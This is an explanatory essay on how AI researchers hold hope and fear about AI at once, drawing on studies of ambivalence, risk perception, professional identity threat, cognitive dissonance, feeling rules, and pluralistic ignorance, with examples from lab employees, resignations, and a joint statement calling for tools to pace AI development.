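Priester and Petty (1996) point out in *The Gradual Threshold Model of Ambivalence* that the formula depends on three times the weaker reaction minus the stronger one. For a researcher with a hope of 6 and a fear of 1, an extra point of fear raises the index by 1.5, while an extra point of hope lowers it by 0.5. A frightening month at work should therefore change a hopeful person's ambivalence more than an encouraging month would.

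But having mixed reactions is different from feeling torn. Priester and Petty cite a correlation of only 0.40 between this index and how ambivalent people said they felt. In their model, the first few conflicting reactions add more to the feeling of conflict than later ones do. Some researchers with scores of 6 and 5 may have got used to the conflict, while others with much less fear may feel torn every day.

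None of the surveys of AI researchers described so far reports such an index, but some evidence exists about the public. *Conditional Values* (2026) reviews research in which positive and negative attitudes to AI coexisted. Positive attitudes correlated with general trust, and negative attitudes with distrust of corporations. If researchers are similar, a scandal at a lab could make them more afraid of AI without making them less hopeful about what it can do.

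### Why beneficial things usually seem safe

Hope and fear can coexist, but people usually see less risk in things they consider more beneficial. In 1994 Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic found that people who like an activity tend to judge its benefits as high and its risks as low, and people who dislike it do the reverse. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, argue that in reality risk and benefit probably go together, because societies tend to ban things that are both dangerous and useless. They think people get this wrong because they rely on a general feeling about the thing instead of judging its risks and benefits separately.

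To test this, they asked 54 students to rate the risks and benefits of 23 things, such as bicycles and nuclear power plants. Some students had only about five seconds for each rating, which left little time for anything except a general feeling. Their risk and benefit ratings had an average correlation of −0.37, compared with −0.12 for students who had no time limit.

In another experiment, Finucane and colleagues had 213 students read short texts about either the risks or the benefits of a technology. A paragraph about the good safety record of nuclear power lowered its average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. It also raised the benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, although it didn't mention benefits. When a text changed the rating it was meant to change, the other rating moved in the predicted direction only 45% of the time. Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues replicated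 the main result in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, except that learning about low benefits did not make a technology seem riskier.

If AI researchers think in the same way, the most hopeful ones should be the calmest, and to some extent this seems to be true. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the German public to rate possible AI developments. Higher benefit ratings went with lower risk ratings in both groups, but the correlation was weaker among the experts (−0.30) than among the public (−0.64). Most of the experts were from Germany, and some claimed only a basic knowledge of AI, so the result may not apply to people at frontier labs.

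The link may be weaker among researchers because they have had years to think about AI. It was also weaker among the students who weren't in a hurry. Another possible reason is that the same capability produces both the benefit and the harm. An AI that understands biology well enough to design a drug may also be able to help someone design a pathogen.

Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, argues that scientific understanding in general gives people more power both to improve the world and to damage it. He quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can separate "the lions from the lambs". Nielsen adds that alignment alone would not solve the problem, because a perfectly obedient AI could serve a doomsday cult.

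A small model shows how this can fit with the earlier experiments. Suppose that each person's rating of AI's benefit is C + L and their rating of its risk is C − L. C is how capable they expect AI to become, and L is how much they like it. If C and L vary independently from person to person, then

Cov(benefit, risk) = Var(C) − Var(L)

Var measures how much people differ from one another, and Cov is positive when people who see more benefit also see more risk. Cov is negative when people differ mainly in how much they like AI, as in most of the experiments, and positive when they differ mainly in how capable they expect AI to become.

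AI researchers disagree widely about future capability, so the link should be weaker among them and could even reverse. Careless answers would also weaken it, so the German figures can't confirm the model. But the model describes how Clark can expect enormous benefits and also be deeply afraid, while a colleague who thinks AI will soon stop improving expects little benefit or harm.

### One forecast, two feelings

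Suppose a researcher gives a 60% chance to a very good outcome, 30% to a middling one and 10% to catastrophe. This person is an optimist, since they think a very good outcome is six times as likely as catastrophe. They also have good reason to be afraid, because few people would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing. Many of the optimists in the AI Impacts survey gave forecasts roughly like this one.

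Whether such a forecast is good news overall depends on how bad the catastrophe is. Say the researcher values the very good outcome at +10, the middling one at +1 and catastrophe at −50. The expected value is then 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 1 − 0.1 × 50 = 1.3. This total is close to zero even though it combines 6.3 units of good with 5 of bad. If a colleague values catastrophe at −100, the total falls to −3.7. The two researchers can agree on every probability and still disagree about whether building the technology is worth the risk.

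Faster progress brings both outcomes closer. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the decisive change comes within five years. The researcher then sees a 12% chance of the very good outcome in that time and a 2% chance of catastrophe. If AI starts to speed up its own development and the 20% rises to 60%, the other two figures rise to 36% and 6%. A researcher whose mother has an incurable disease might both welcome and dread this speedup.

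So far the example assumes that speed does not affect the outcome. If faster progress leaves less time for safety work, the forecast may get worse, for instance to 50% very good, 30% middling and 20% catastrophe. The chance of a very good outcome within five years is then 30%, two and a half times as high as before the speed-up. The chance of catastrophe in the same period is 12%, six times as high, so the researcher's reasons for fear have grown more than the reasons for hope.

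### Confusion, self-interest or a pose

The forecast of 60%, 30% and 10% shows that a person can be both optimistic and terrified without being confused. Some people who say they are both may still be confused, feeling almost certain that things will go well and also almost certain that they will go badly. An interviewer could check for this by asking for the probability of each outcome on a different day and seeing whether the answers add up to about 100%. The AI Impacts survey could not detect this mistake because respondents' answers had to add up to 100%.

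Self-interest is harder to rule out. Clark and Amodei helped found Anthropic, which benefits when people believe that AI is powerful. Hope encourages that belief, and fear can too, so some critics call the warnings marketing. Amodei wrote in 2024 that Anthropic had avoided talking much about the benefits of AI, partly because companies that do so can come across as propagandists. That doesn't answer the critics, because their objection is to the warnings.

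A financial interest can also influence what people sincerely believe. In the 2026 essay, Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". That conclusion is convenient for the head of an AI company, although by June Anthropic was calling for the option of a pause.

Money is probably not the main cause of mixed views, because many people without a financial stake seem to hold them too. Ambivalent scientists were the largest group in the survey by Bao, Calice and Brossard, and most of them presumably own no part of a frontier lab. Nielsen, who works at a research institute, described his own conflict about AI as sometimes "gut-wrenching" and considered taking his book on neural networks offline. A better test would be to follow people as they join labs, leave them or sell their shares, and see whether their hopes and fears change.

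The mixture could also be a pose. Seeing both sides of a controversial subject can make a speaker look thoughtful, and Clark was talking to an audience he expected to share many of his views. His story about the phone calls comes from the same talk, so it isn't independent evidence of how he feels in private. The post about the boat is better evidence of consistency, because he wrote it years before Anthropic existed, but it mainly documents a concern about safety. Anonymous surveys are more useful, since respondents can't improve their reputations by answering. Respondents also express mixed views, though the surveys mostly record beliefs rather than feelings.

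People's willingness to make sacrifices is another clue to how afraid they are. Clark urged the public to force companies to publish data about jobs, mental health and misaligned AI. Such rules would burden Anthropic, but asking for them is a smaller sacrifice than publishing the data voluntarily. Delaying a profitable model because of a safety worry would be stronger evidence of fear, if the model was otherwise ready.

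A better test would ask researchers to rate their hope and fear separately and anonymously, several times a week, before and after the release of a much more capable model. If they see capability as the source of both benefit and harm, both ratings should rise after the release. If their ratings mostly reflect a general liking for AI, fear should fall as hope rises. If someone is only posing, their private fear rating should stay low whatever they say in public. The ratings would be less helpful for detecting self-interest, because someone whose beliefs are influenced by the shares they own may sincerely feel everything they report.

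## Professional identity: automating one's own work and building what one fears

Researchers who are trying to automate AI research have two reasons for unease that most people don't share. If they succeed, AI may take over the work they spent years learning to do. If that AI leads to a catastrophe, they will have helped to cause it. A researcher may hate the thought of being useless even if they consider extinction practically impossible, or feel guilty about what their company is building even if they would happily retire tomorrow.

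### When a change at work threatens who someone is

The management scholar Jennifer Petriglieri (2011), in *Under Threat*, defined an identity threat as an experience that a person sees as potentially harming an identity's "value, meanings, or enactment". Many later studies use this definition. *Perception of AI-induced occupational replacement risk and withdrawal behavior*, which applies it to workers who expect AI to replace them, explains that value is the esteem attached to an identity and enactment is the activity that expresses it. A researcher's identity would lose value if nobody admired the skill any more, change in meaning if "researcher" came to mean someone who approves an AI's proposals, and become impossible to enact if no experiments were left for a person to run.

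Whether something threatens a person depends on how they interpret it. Felix, Tiussi and colleagues (2023) note in *The great pretenders?*, a study of 71 remote workers in Brazil, that the same encounter can threaten one person and leave another indifferent. For example, a model that writes excellent code mostly threatens people who think of themselves as excellent programmers.

People respond to a threat to their identity by protecting the identity or restructuring it. They may protect it by criticising whatever threatens it, hiding the identity from others or emphasising its merits. They may restructure it by caring about it less, changing what it means to them or giving it up. An AI researcher could collect examples of the model's stupid mistakes, decide that family matters more than work, redefine research as choosing good questions, or retrain as a teacher. *Exploring the social identity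 threat response framework* analysed 84 written accounts of identity threats and found initial support for this theory. It also found that some people took constructive action, asked for help or ignored the threat, and ignoring it is probably tempting for a researcher with a deadline.

A later paper, also called *Under threat*, argues that threats to an occupational identity cause negative emotions and make people look for feedback. Such threats can also make people resist a new technology, and *Identity Threats as a Reason for Resistance to Artificial Intelligence* uses this idea to study the attitudes of medical students and professionals. AI researchers are in a stranger position than doctors because they are building the technology that threatens them.

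### "You become irrelevant"

Six of the 25 people Field and colleagues interviewed raised the loss of human relevance or employment. A professor put it most bluntly, saying "You become irrelevant" because companies wouldn't need so many researchers once AI improved itself.

Three times as many interviewees worried that automated research would amplify other risks, so replacement was not the main fear. However, the interviewers were asking about risks to the world, so people may not have thought to mention their own careers, or may have been embarrassed to in a conversation about intelligence explosions. The replacement category also combines relevance with employment, which a person can lose separately. For example, an engineer with valuable shares in a frontier lab might never need another salary but still miss being good at something.

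For *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. One, who had been programming for 25 years, called the change "the end of an era" and said that feeling competent at programming was a core part of their professional satisfaction. Another described "coming to work every day to put myself out of a job". A third felt optimistic in the short term but expected AI eventually to do everything and make "me and many others irrelevant". Employees did not answer anonymously, so they had a reason to sound more cheerful than they were, which makes the gloomy remarks more credible.

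The remarks in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) are gloomier still. One employee says that on days when everything works, "I can't help but think nothing I do matters". When something broke, the same employee realised they no longer knew what they had been doing. Another regretted that people now ask Claude for the small bits of help they used to ask each other for. Anthropic chose which remarks to publish, so we can't tell from them how common these feelings are.

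Many researchers seem to cope by changing how they see their job. If AI writes the code, a researcher can still come up with ideas and judge which experiments are worth running. Employees in the 2025 study kept high-level design and questions of "taste" for themselves, but many said the boundary kept shifting.

Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when the researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked its models what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 won 64% of the time. Because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when people had chosen badly, this does not show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. METR and Epoch AI also found models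 weak at open-ended research later that year. But a researcher who has given up coding and now takes pride in good taste may have to give up that part of the work too.

For now, AI seems to make technical workers more valuable. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 of them about how AI had changed the value of what they produced. Their median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times the value without AI, depending on the question. One question asked how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. These answers may be too high, because people in an earlier METR study overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by 40 percentage points on average.

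A simple model shows why becoming more valuable may not be reassuring. Suppose AI instantly does a share s of a job and a person does the rest. The person can then finish 1/(1 − s) times as many projects as before. That is twice as many when AI does half the job, ten times as many at 90%, and a hundred times as many at 99%. When AI does 100%, nobody needs the person. In this model, researchers are most productive just before they become unnecessary, so a record month at work could make them both proud and worried.

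### The mathematicians' declaration

Mathematicians face something similar. On September 11, 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration criticising AI companies for using famous problems as a benchmark. Howlett (2026) reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that the declaration came a week after AI resolved one of the field's biggest open problems. Terence Tao, one of the 25, posted the text as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026).

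The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they object that the solution is not the main point. When a person solved a famous problem, that was a sign of new insight, which other mathematicians then spent years simplifying until they could teach it to students. A company that rushes to announce solutions leaves no time for this, or for crediting earlier work. The medallists warn that mass-producing "true/false" statements could "destroy fertile ground". They also worry about students, who learn to do research by working on problems their teachers choose for them.

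In Petriglieri's terms, the harm is mainly to the meaning of being a mathematician. The declaration doesn't mention the signatories' own jobs or status. It would be unfair to treat it as a symptom of hurt pride, because whether solutions without understanding are bad for mathematics doesn't depend on how the signatories feel.

In *The mathematicians rebel against AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) is disturbed by a future in which economists get their answers by pressing a button. He calls it "not altogether pleasant" for him, given "how much personal status I have wrapped up" in certain ways of thinking. Yet he expects AI to bring economics enormous benefits, so he can regret what it does to his own standing without concluding that anyone should stop it.

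Mathematicians have responded in most of the ways the theory predicts. One quoted by the University of Edinburgh compares mathematical ideas to children and develops them without AI, which protects the old identity. Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* cites a New Scientist article in which Tao urges colleagues to reimagine what it means to be a mathematician. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), on the site Proofs and Prompts, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicts that the Fields medallists' objections "will not age well" because ideas of what counts as understanding and proof have always evolved. More than 7,000 people had signed the medallists' letter by then. Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, did not sign it and published *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026).

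Michael Harris (2026), in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, writes that mathematicians are watching AI "with fascination as well as foreboding", which could also describe many AI researchers. But AI came to mathematics largely from outside, so the medallists can appeal to "the humans in control of this new technology", whereas an engineer at a frontier lab is one of those humans. Mathematicians also value understanding for its own sake. An AI researcher who mostly wants a better model loses less when nobody understands how it was produced, though that lack of understanding may be dangerous.

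### People who are glad to hand over the work

One Anthropic engineer had expected to feel scared or bored by this point, but was excited instead. "I thought that I really enjoyed writing code," the engineer said, but they found that they instead enjoyed what they got out of it. On average, employees estimated that 44% of the work they did with Claude was work they wouldn't have enjoyed doing themselves. The median participant in METR's survey said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep their AI tools for that month.

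Studies of software workers outside the frontier labs also find mixed reactions. In *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), many participants described writing code as an important part of who they were, and felt a growing gap between that identity and their current work. In *Technostress in the Age of AI* (2026), the theme of AI as an opportunity rather than a career threat came up 29 times among software professionals, and uncertainty about the value of expertise came up 24 times. These people mostly use AI that others have built. The people building it have presumably thought about automation for longer and may mind it less.

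A few would even welcome AI replacing people in general. The journalist Jasmine Sun, who has interviewed frontier-lab researchers off the record, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026 about a man at a conference workshop who worried that humans, whom he called "the monkeys", might still be in charge after AGI. Sun doesn't think this view is common in the labs.

Some researchers' fear for humanity may come from fear for their own position, with "I am becoming obsolete" turning into "we are all becoming obsolete". If this explained the fear in general, researchers who are glad to hand over their work should also be relaxed about catastrophe, but none of these studies tested this. Asking researchers how they would feel if AI safely took over all their work while they kept their income would help separate the two fears.

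### The discomfort of acting against one's beliefs

In *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson observes that the people who build AI like to write that they should perhaps stop, and then mostly go back to building more powerful AI. He thinks they are pleading in their writing for the world to make them slow down, even as they speed up AI development through their work.

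Psychologists have a well-known theory about this sort of conflict. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of acting against one's own beliefs, and the pressure to change one or the other. Leon Festinger, who introduced the theory in 1957, thought the discomfort depends on how many of a person's beliefs conflict with the behaviour, how many support it, and how important they all are. Psychologists often write this as

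M = D/(D + C)

where D is the total weight of the conflicting beliefs and C is the total weight of the supporting ones. Suppose a researcher's belief that AI could kill everyone has a weight of 6, and the beliefs in favour of the job, such as that it is interesting and could help cure diseases, add up to 4. M is then 0.6. Leaving the job removes the conflict. If the researcher stays but comes to think the risk is smaller, so that D falls to 3, M drops to about 0.43.

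The researcher can also add to C without changing D, by moving to a safety team, campaigning for regulation, or deciding that somebody else would build the technology anyway. If these add 5 to C, M falls to 0.4, lower than if the researcher had halved the weight of the fear. The numbers are invented, but they show how people could make themselves fairly comfortable in the job while still sincerely saying that AI might kill everyone.

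The evidence for dissonance is weaker than its fame suggests. In Festinger's best-known experiment, from 1959, students did a boring task and then told the next person it was fun. Those who received $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those who received $20, supposedly because $1 was too little to justify the lie and they had to persuade themselves it was partly true. In 2024, David Vaidis and colleagues published a replication of a related experiment with almost 4,900 participants in 39 laboratories. Students who wrote an essay against their own opinion did move towards the essay's position, but it made no difference whether they had felt free to refuse. According to the theory, it should have, because people who had no choice already have an excuse for what they wrote.

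### Some who left and some who stayed

Mrinank Sharma joined Anthropic in August 2023 and later led its safeguards research team. He left on February 9, 2026, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk*, and that day posted a letter to his colleagues in which he wrote that the world was in peril from AI, bioweapons and "a whole series of interconnected crises".

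The American Bazaar quotes Sharma as writing that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", and reads this as a hint that Anthropic doesn't practise what it says in public. heise online's *AI security expert resigns from Anthropic, says the world is in danger* adds that he had felt pressure within the company to push aside what really matters. But Sharma also wrote that he had seen this difficulty in himself and in society generally, so the letter is not only an accusation against his employer. Frankie Elliott reported for the radio station LBC that he planned to study poetry and devote himself to what he called "courageous speech".

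Sharma's remark about values and actions is close to a textbook description of cognitive dissonance, and he responded by leaving. But leaving has a drawback even for someone who wants AI to be safe, because Sharma had been working on safeguards and Anthropic can build the next model without him.

When Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 over the dangers of self-improving AI, his colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment science, wrote publicly that Coxon was correct. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he added, in a passage Thompson quotes. Hubinger has nevertheless stayed at Anthropic. Someone who thinks alignment is the most urgent problem in the world has an obvious reason to work where the most capable models are.

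Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher who wrote about predictable updating, announced in late 2025 that he was joining Anthropic to work on the character of its models. At the time, he put the chance that technology like this would destroy humanity's future in double digits, and he wrote that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone. He took the job anyway because he thought he could do more good there than elsewhere.

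Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't.

Sun heard a wider range of reasons in her interviews. Some lab researchers were optimistic about what AI would do for humanity, and some were convinced that nobody could stop it. Others wanted to secure their own future in case AI leaves most people in a "permanent underclass". They keep building because they fear replacement and expect the people who own part of the technology to be safest when it takes everyone's job. When Sun asked researchers what they would advise an ordinary 17-year-old, most admitted they had no idea. Her account is second-hand and leaves out names, so nobody can check how typical these people are.

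### Nuclear weapons scientists and climate scientists

Other scientists have worked on things they had reason to fear. In the late 1980s, the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, a former anti-nuclear activist, began fieldwork among nuclear weapons designers at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. In *Nuclear Rites* (1996), he describes how they came to feel at ease with the work. They were not especially warlike, and some had liberal politics or were active in their churches. Most believed that the weapons existed to deter war, so a well-designed bomb was one that nobody would ever use.

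Training made this belief easier to live with. Newcomers learned from experienced designers and gained standing by taking part in nuclear tests, which Gusterson compares to rites of passage. When a bomb exploded as they had predicted, the designers felt that people could control such weapons. Gusterson thinks both the scientists and the protesters learned what to feel from those around them. He doesn't treat the scientists' calm as a delusion or the protesters' fear as the natural response.

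The belief at frontier labs that a careful company should lead because AI is coming anyway resembles the weapons scientists' belief in deterrence. Gusterson's work also suggests that AI safety researchers may partly have learned their dread from each other. But the Livermore scientists had learned to be at ease, while Hubinger and Carlsmith say openly that their employer's technology could kill everyone. Successful tests reassured the bomb designers, but a successful test of an AI model often reveals new and worrying abilities. The designers could also leave the decision to use a bomb to an elected government, whereas AI companies sell their models to the public within months. And AI models might take over the design of their successors, which was never a risk with bombs.

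Climate scientists are a better comparison in one respect, because they also spend their working days thinking about a slow disaster they can't prevent alone. In a 2017 study, Lesley Head and Theresa Harada interviewed a small group of Australian climate scientists about their emotions. The scientists coped by emphasising that science is dispassionate, suppressing painful feelings, joking, and switching off after work. They also enjoyed their research, and distancing themselves from its implications helped them continue.

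An AI researcher may well do the same, but climate scientists' work contributes very little to the warming they measure, so they have no reason to feel guilty when it goes well. The comparison therefore suits an independent evaluator at METR better than an engineer who trains new models at OpenAI. Much of the strain that Head and Harada describe also came from Australian politics, where climate denial was influential, and a few interviews in one country can't show how climate scientists feel in general.

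### Whether dissonance explains more than sincere belief

Anthropic has long justified its existence by arguing that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better for developers who care about safety to be at the frontier. For an employee who believes this, fearing AI and building it may not conflict.

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if careless companies lead the field and 10% if a careful one does. If someone founds a careful company with a 30% chance of taking the lead, the overall risk falls to 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 20% = 17%. The founder can be terrified by a 17% chance of catastrophe and still be acting consistently. But another competitor may also make every company hurry. If that haste adds four percentage points to the risk, the total is 21%, and the world would have been safer without the careful company.

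People who accept the argument and people who reject it can therefore agree about how dangerous AI is. They disagree about how much more careful the careful company is and how much it speeds up the race. Nobody can measure either quantity well, and employees' estimates can easily be distorted by wishful thinking because their salaries and friendships depend on the answer.

Feeling bad about the work isn't good evidence of dissonance. A surgeon who amputates a leg to save a patient's life has done the right thing and may still be upset about the loss. Asking governments to slow everyone down, as more than 1,000 lab employees did in July 2026, isn't good evidence either. A company that would gladly stop if its rivals did, but sees no point in stopping alone, would behave in the way Thompson finds so strange.

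If dissonance leads people to adjust their beliefs to fit their jobs, they should find the "better us than others" argument more convincing after joining a lab than before, even if they have learned nothing new about the competition. If they are sincere, the belief should come first and change mainly with the evidence. None of the surveys of AI researchers described so far followed people as they joined labs, so they can't test this.

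The calmest of Field and colleagues' interviewees were largely academics, which doesn't fit very well with the simplest version of the theory, in which lab employees calm themselves by lowering their estimate of the risk. Festinger's $1 and $20 experiment also suggests that highly paid people should feel the least pressure to change their minds, because the money already explains why they do the work. If so, well-paid staff at frontier labs can stay frightened more easily than poorly paid staff could. Someone who suspects the labs of self-interest would expect the opposite, though the 1959 experiment is weak evidence for any claim about AI researchers.

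For most of what researchers say and do, then, dissonance explains little that sincere belief does not. It is more useful for explaining Hinton's "excuse", or why someone might examine the case for quitting less carefully than the case for staying. An enforceable agreement between the companies to slow down would test the two explanations much better than another interview could. Researchers who had stayed only because others would build the technology anyway would no longer have that reason. If they then found a new reason to carry on at full speed, dissonance would look like the better explanation.

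## How unease is voiced or kept quiet among researchers

What researchers say about their fears also depends on who is listening. Most workplaces have unwritten rules about which feelings people may show, which the sociologist Arlie Hochschild called feeling rules. In *The Managed Heart* (1983), she described flight attendants who had to stay cheerful with rude passengers. Some only acted cheerful, while others tried to feel it. An AI researcher might similarly hide her dread from sceptical colleagues, or play it up among worried ones. So the unease a visitor hears in a lab or university isn't a reliable measure of how much researchers feel.

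### Open talk in the labs, caution in the universities

All seven frontier-lab employees whom Field and colleagues interviewed said people at work regularly discussed recursive self-improvement. One was impressed that the company's leaders raised the worries themselves and encouraged staff to think about them. Another said the discussions included colleagues who don't believe in AGI. In the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, a commentator calls Jack Clark's view of AI as a "real and mysterious creature" the norm inside the labs, though this is only an impression.

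A doctoral student said that anyone at a university who brings up the idea of an intelligence explosion risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", while the same ideas circulate "quite liberally in Silicon Valley". A professor called scepticism a cultural habit of academia, where "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough". One lab scientist, guessing from outside academia, thought academics avoided the subject for fear of losing funding.

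Academics have historical reasons for caution. In earlier decades, AI researchers made grand promises and lost investors' trust when the results fell short. People in the field call these periods of lost trust AI winters, and usually date them to the mid-1970s and the early 1990s. Galanos (2023), in *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, considers the term misleading because many AI applications kept developing through both periods. But a professor who remembers students struggling to find jobs in the field may still be wary of the word "superintelligence".

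A culture can make a subject easy or hard to raise without determining what everyone thinks about it, and the people who described these cultures didn't always share the prevailing view. The professor who talked about academic scepticism saw no obstacle to AI doing the work of a PhD student. The lab scientist who praised the company's leaders expected self-improvement to come gradually.

The interviews also contain a little evidence from outside the United States. A professor at a Chinese university said that when they mention an intelligence explosion on Weibo, a Chinese social network, people reply that it is impossible or years away. The professor described Chinese AI companies as "very application oriented" and mainly interested in making money. Several interviewees reported similar scepticism in Europe, particularly in Germany and Britain. Field and colleagues rightly call these comparisons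 speculative. Replies on Weibo show little about what engineers at a Chinese lab such as DeepSeek think, and the professor who reported them was among the more worried interviewees.

### Why labs and universities might differ

Lab employees may know more than academics, may have joined because they already expected fast progress, may have money at stake, or may have picked up their colleagues' opinions. These explanations lead to different predictions about what happens when a researcher changes jobs or answers anonymously.

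| Explanation | After joining a lab | In an anonymous survey | After leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better information | Expects faster progress after seeing internal results | Gives the same answer as in public | Keeps the view until the information is out of date |
| Selection | Already expected fast progress | Gives the same answer as in public | Keeps the view |
| Commercial incentive | Talks up progress more | Sounds more doubtful than in public | Talks it up less after selling any shares |
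| Conformity | Drifts towards colleagues' views | Sounds different if the agreement was only outward | Drifts towards new colleagues' views |

Lab employees mostly favour the first explanation. They have seen sceptics proved wrong before, and one found it "ironic" that academics seemed less informed than many politicians. They may have a point, given their early access to new models. But *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?*, an older essay, points out that having proved sceptics wrong doesn't guarantee being right about the future. That logic is still sound, although one of the essay's examples of an overconfident prediction, self-driving cars, has aged badly now that driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities.

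Selection could produce a large gap without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 20% of AI researchers expect AI to automate their field soon, and they are four times as likely as the others to join a lab. Half of the people in the labs would then hold this view. Some interviewees at the labs said "deep believers" often move there from academia.

Sceptical interviewees pointed out that labs answer to investors, who like to hear about rapid progress, while academics answer to reviewers, who look for mistakes. The incentive to exaggerate predates today's labs, however. Galanos interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain, mostly between 2017 and 2019, and many admitted that they often had to exaggerate slightly to win funding. Fear can be part of the sales pitch too. In *Ask Me Anything*, Bareis (2026) treats talk of an apocalypse as one ingredient of the hype around ChatGPT. But in Field's anonymous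 interviews, where lab employees had nothing to sell, they also expected fast progress and serious danger. That counts against deliberate exaggeration, though some people may have come to believe their own pitch.

Conformity is the best explanation of the ridicule, because better information could explain why a lab scientist expects an intelligence explosion but not why a doctoral student is afraid to mention one. The four former lab employees interviewed had mixed views about whether there was a clear path to automated AI research. Their old colleagues' influence may have worn off, or people with doubts may be more likely to leave, but four people are too few to tell.

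Selection and better information probably explain most of the difference in what people believe, while conformity probably explains much of the difference in what they say aloud. Checking this would require questioning the same researchers before, during and after their time at a lab.

### The certainty trough

Lab employees may know the technology best without being the most confident about it. In *The Certainty Trough*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1998) calls it an oversimplification to assume that the people who know a technology best trust it most. He had studied nuclear missile guidance, where the engineers who tested a missile knew how many assumptions went into its accuracy figure. Officials who only received the figure could treat it as a fact, while people committed to a rival weapon had good reason to doubt it.

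The people who produce knowledge about a technology are fairly uncertain about it. Those who rely on the technology without producing the knowledge are the most certain, while outsiders who distrust it are more uncertain. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work, the middle group forms a dip called the certainty trough.

Climate science offers a similar example. "The more you know about models, the less you trust them," the climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe told The Christian Science Monitor in *Behind the climate hype*. She still uses the models, but tests them harder. But the anthropologist Myanna Lahsen, who observed and interviewed climate modellers, found that they were sometimes worse than users at spotting their own models' flaws. She also found it hard to tell producers from users, because several groups build parts of the same model.

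AI labs fit the trough fairly well when it comes to whether anyone understands or can control the models. Clark says that people grow these systems more than they build them, while a customer who gets a correct answer every day has little reason to think about what might be going on inside. But the labs don't fit when it comes to how fast AI will improve, because their employees are more confident than academics that the path to automated research is clear.

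Lahsen's difficulty is even greater with AI. An engineer who trains Claude also uses Claude to write code all day, so she is both producer and user. She may doubt the model like a producer when she reads its safety tests and trust it like a user when a deadline is close. Academics are also hard to place, because many of them invented methods that the labs use but have never seen a frontier model in training. MacKenzie may eventually settle some of this, as he is beginning research on AI's foundation models, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Donald MacKenzie* page.

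### When everyone thinks they are the only one

People often infer what others think from how they behave, which can mislead a whole group at once. In pluralistic ignorance, many people privately hold a view, but each wrongly thinks that few others do. In a 1993 study, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found that Princeton students felt less comfortable with drinking on campus than they thought the average student did. Because most of them hid their discomfort, they seemed comfortable to one another.

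The same thing could happen in a computer science department. Suppose 60 of 100 researchers are worried about self-improving AI, but each will say so only if they think at least 30 colleagues agree. If each guesses that only ten do, nobody speaks, and the silence seems to confirm the guess. Publishing the true figure would get all 60 talking, without changing anyone's opinion of AI.

Small differences can also decide whether people speak at all. In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people. One will riot whatever happens, another will join once one person is rioting, another once two are, and so on, so in the end everybody riots. If the person who needed one rioter needs two instead, nobody joins the first. Two groups of AI researchers with almost the same private worries could similarly differ widely in how much they say publicly. A director who raises the subject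 first, as leaders at some labs do, may be enough to get others talking.

There is no good evidence yet of how common pluralistic ignorance is among AI researchers. A doctoral student told Field and colleagues that most AI researchers probably don't think about the problem. In the AI Impacts survey, far more respondents took an extremely bad outcome seriously than had thought extensively about smarter-than-human AI. So the student may be right about how much researchers think about the danger, but may underestimate how many would take it seriously if asked. A survey could test this by asking researchers what they think and then what they guess their colleagues think.

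This kind of ignorance is less likely inside the labs, where people talk about the subject openly. But an engineer at OpenAI may still have little idea what engineers at Google or DeepSeek think, and engineers at each company may assume that the others want to go as fast as possible.

### What "Pacing the Frontier" made public

On July 28, 2026, employees of competing labs published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet. They describe a real risk that AI will improve faster than people can understand or control it, and say that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone.

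John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Something is common knowledge when everybody knows it, everybody knows that the others know it, and so on. People can have many private conversations and still be unsure what the others think, but a public list of signatures lets them all see at the same time who has signed.

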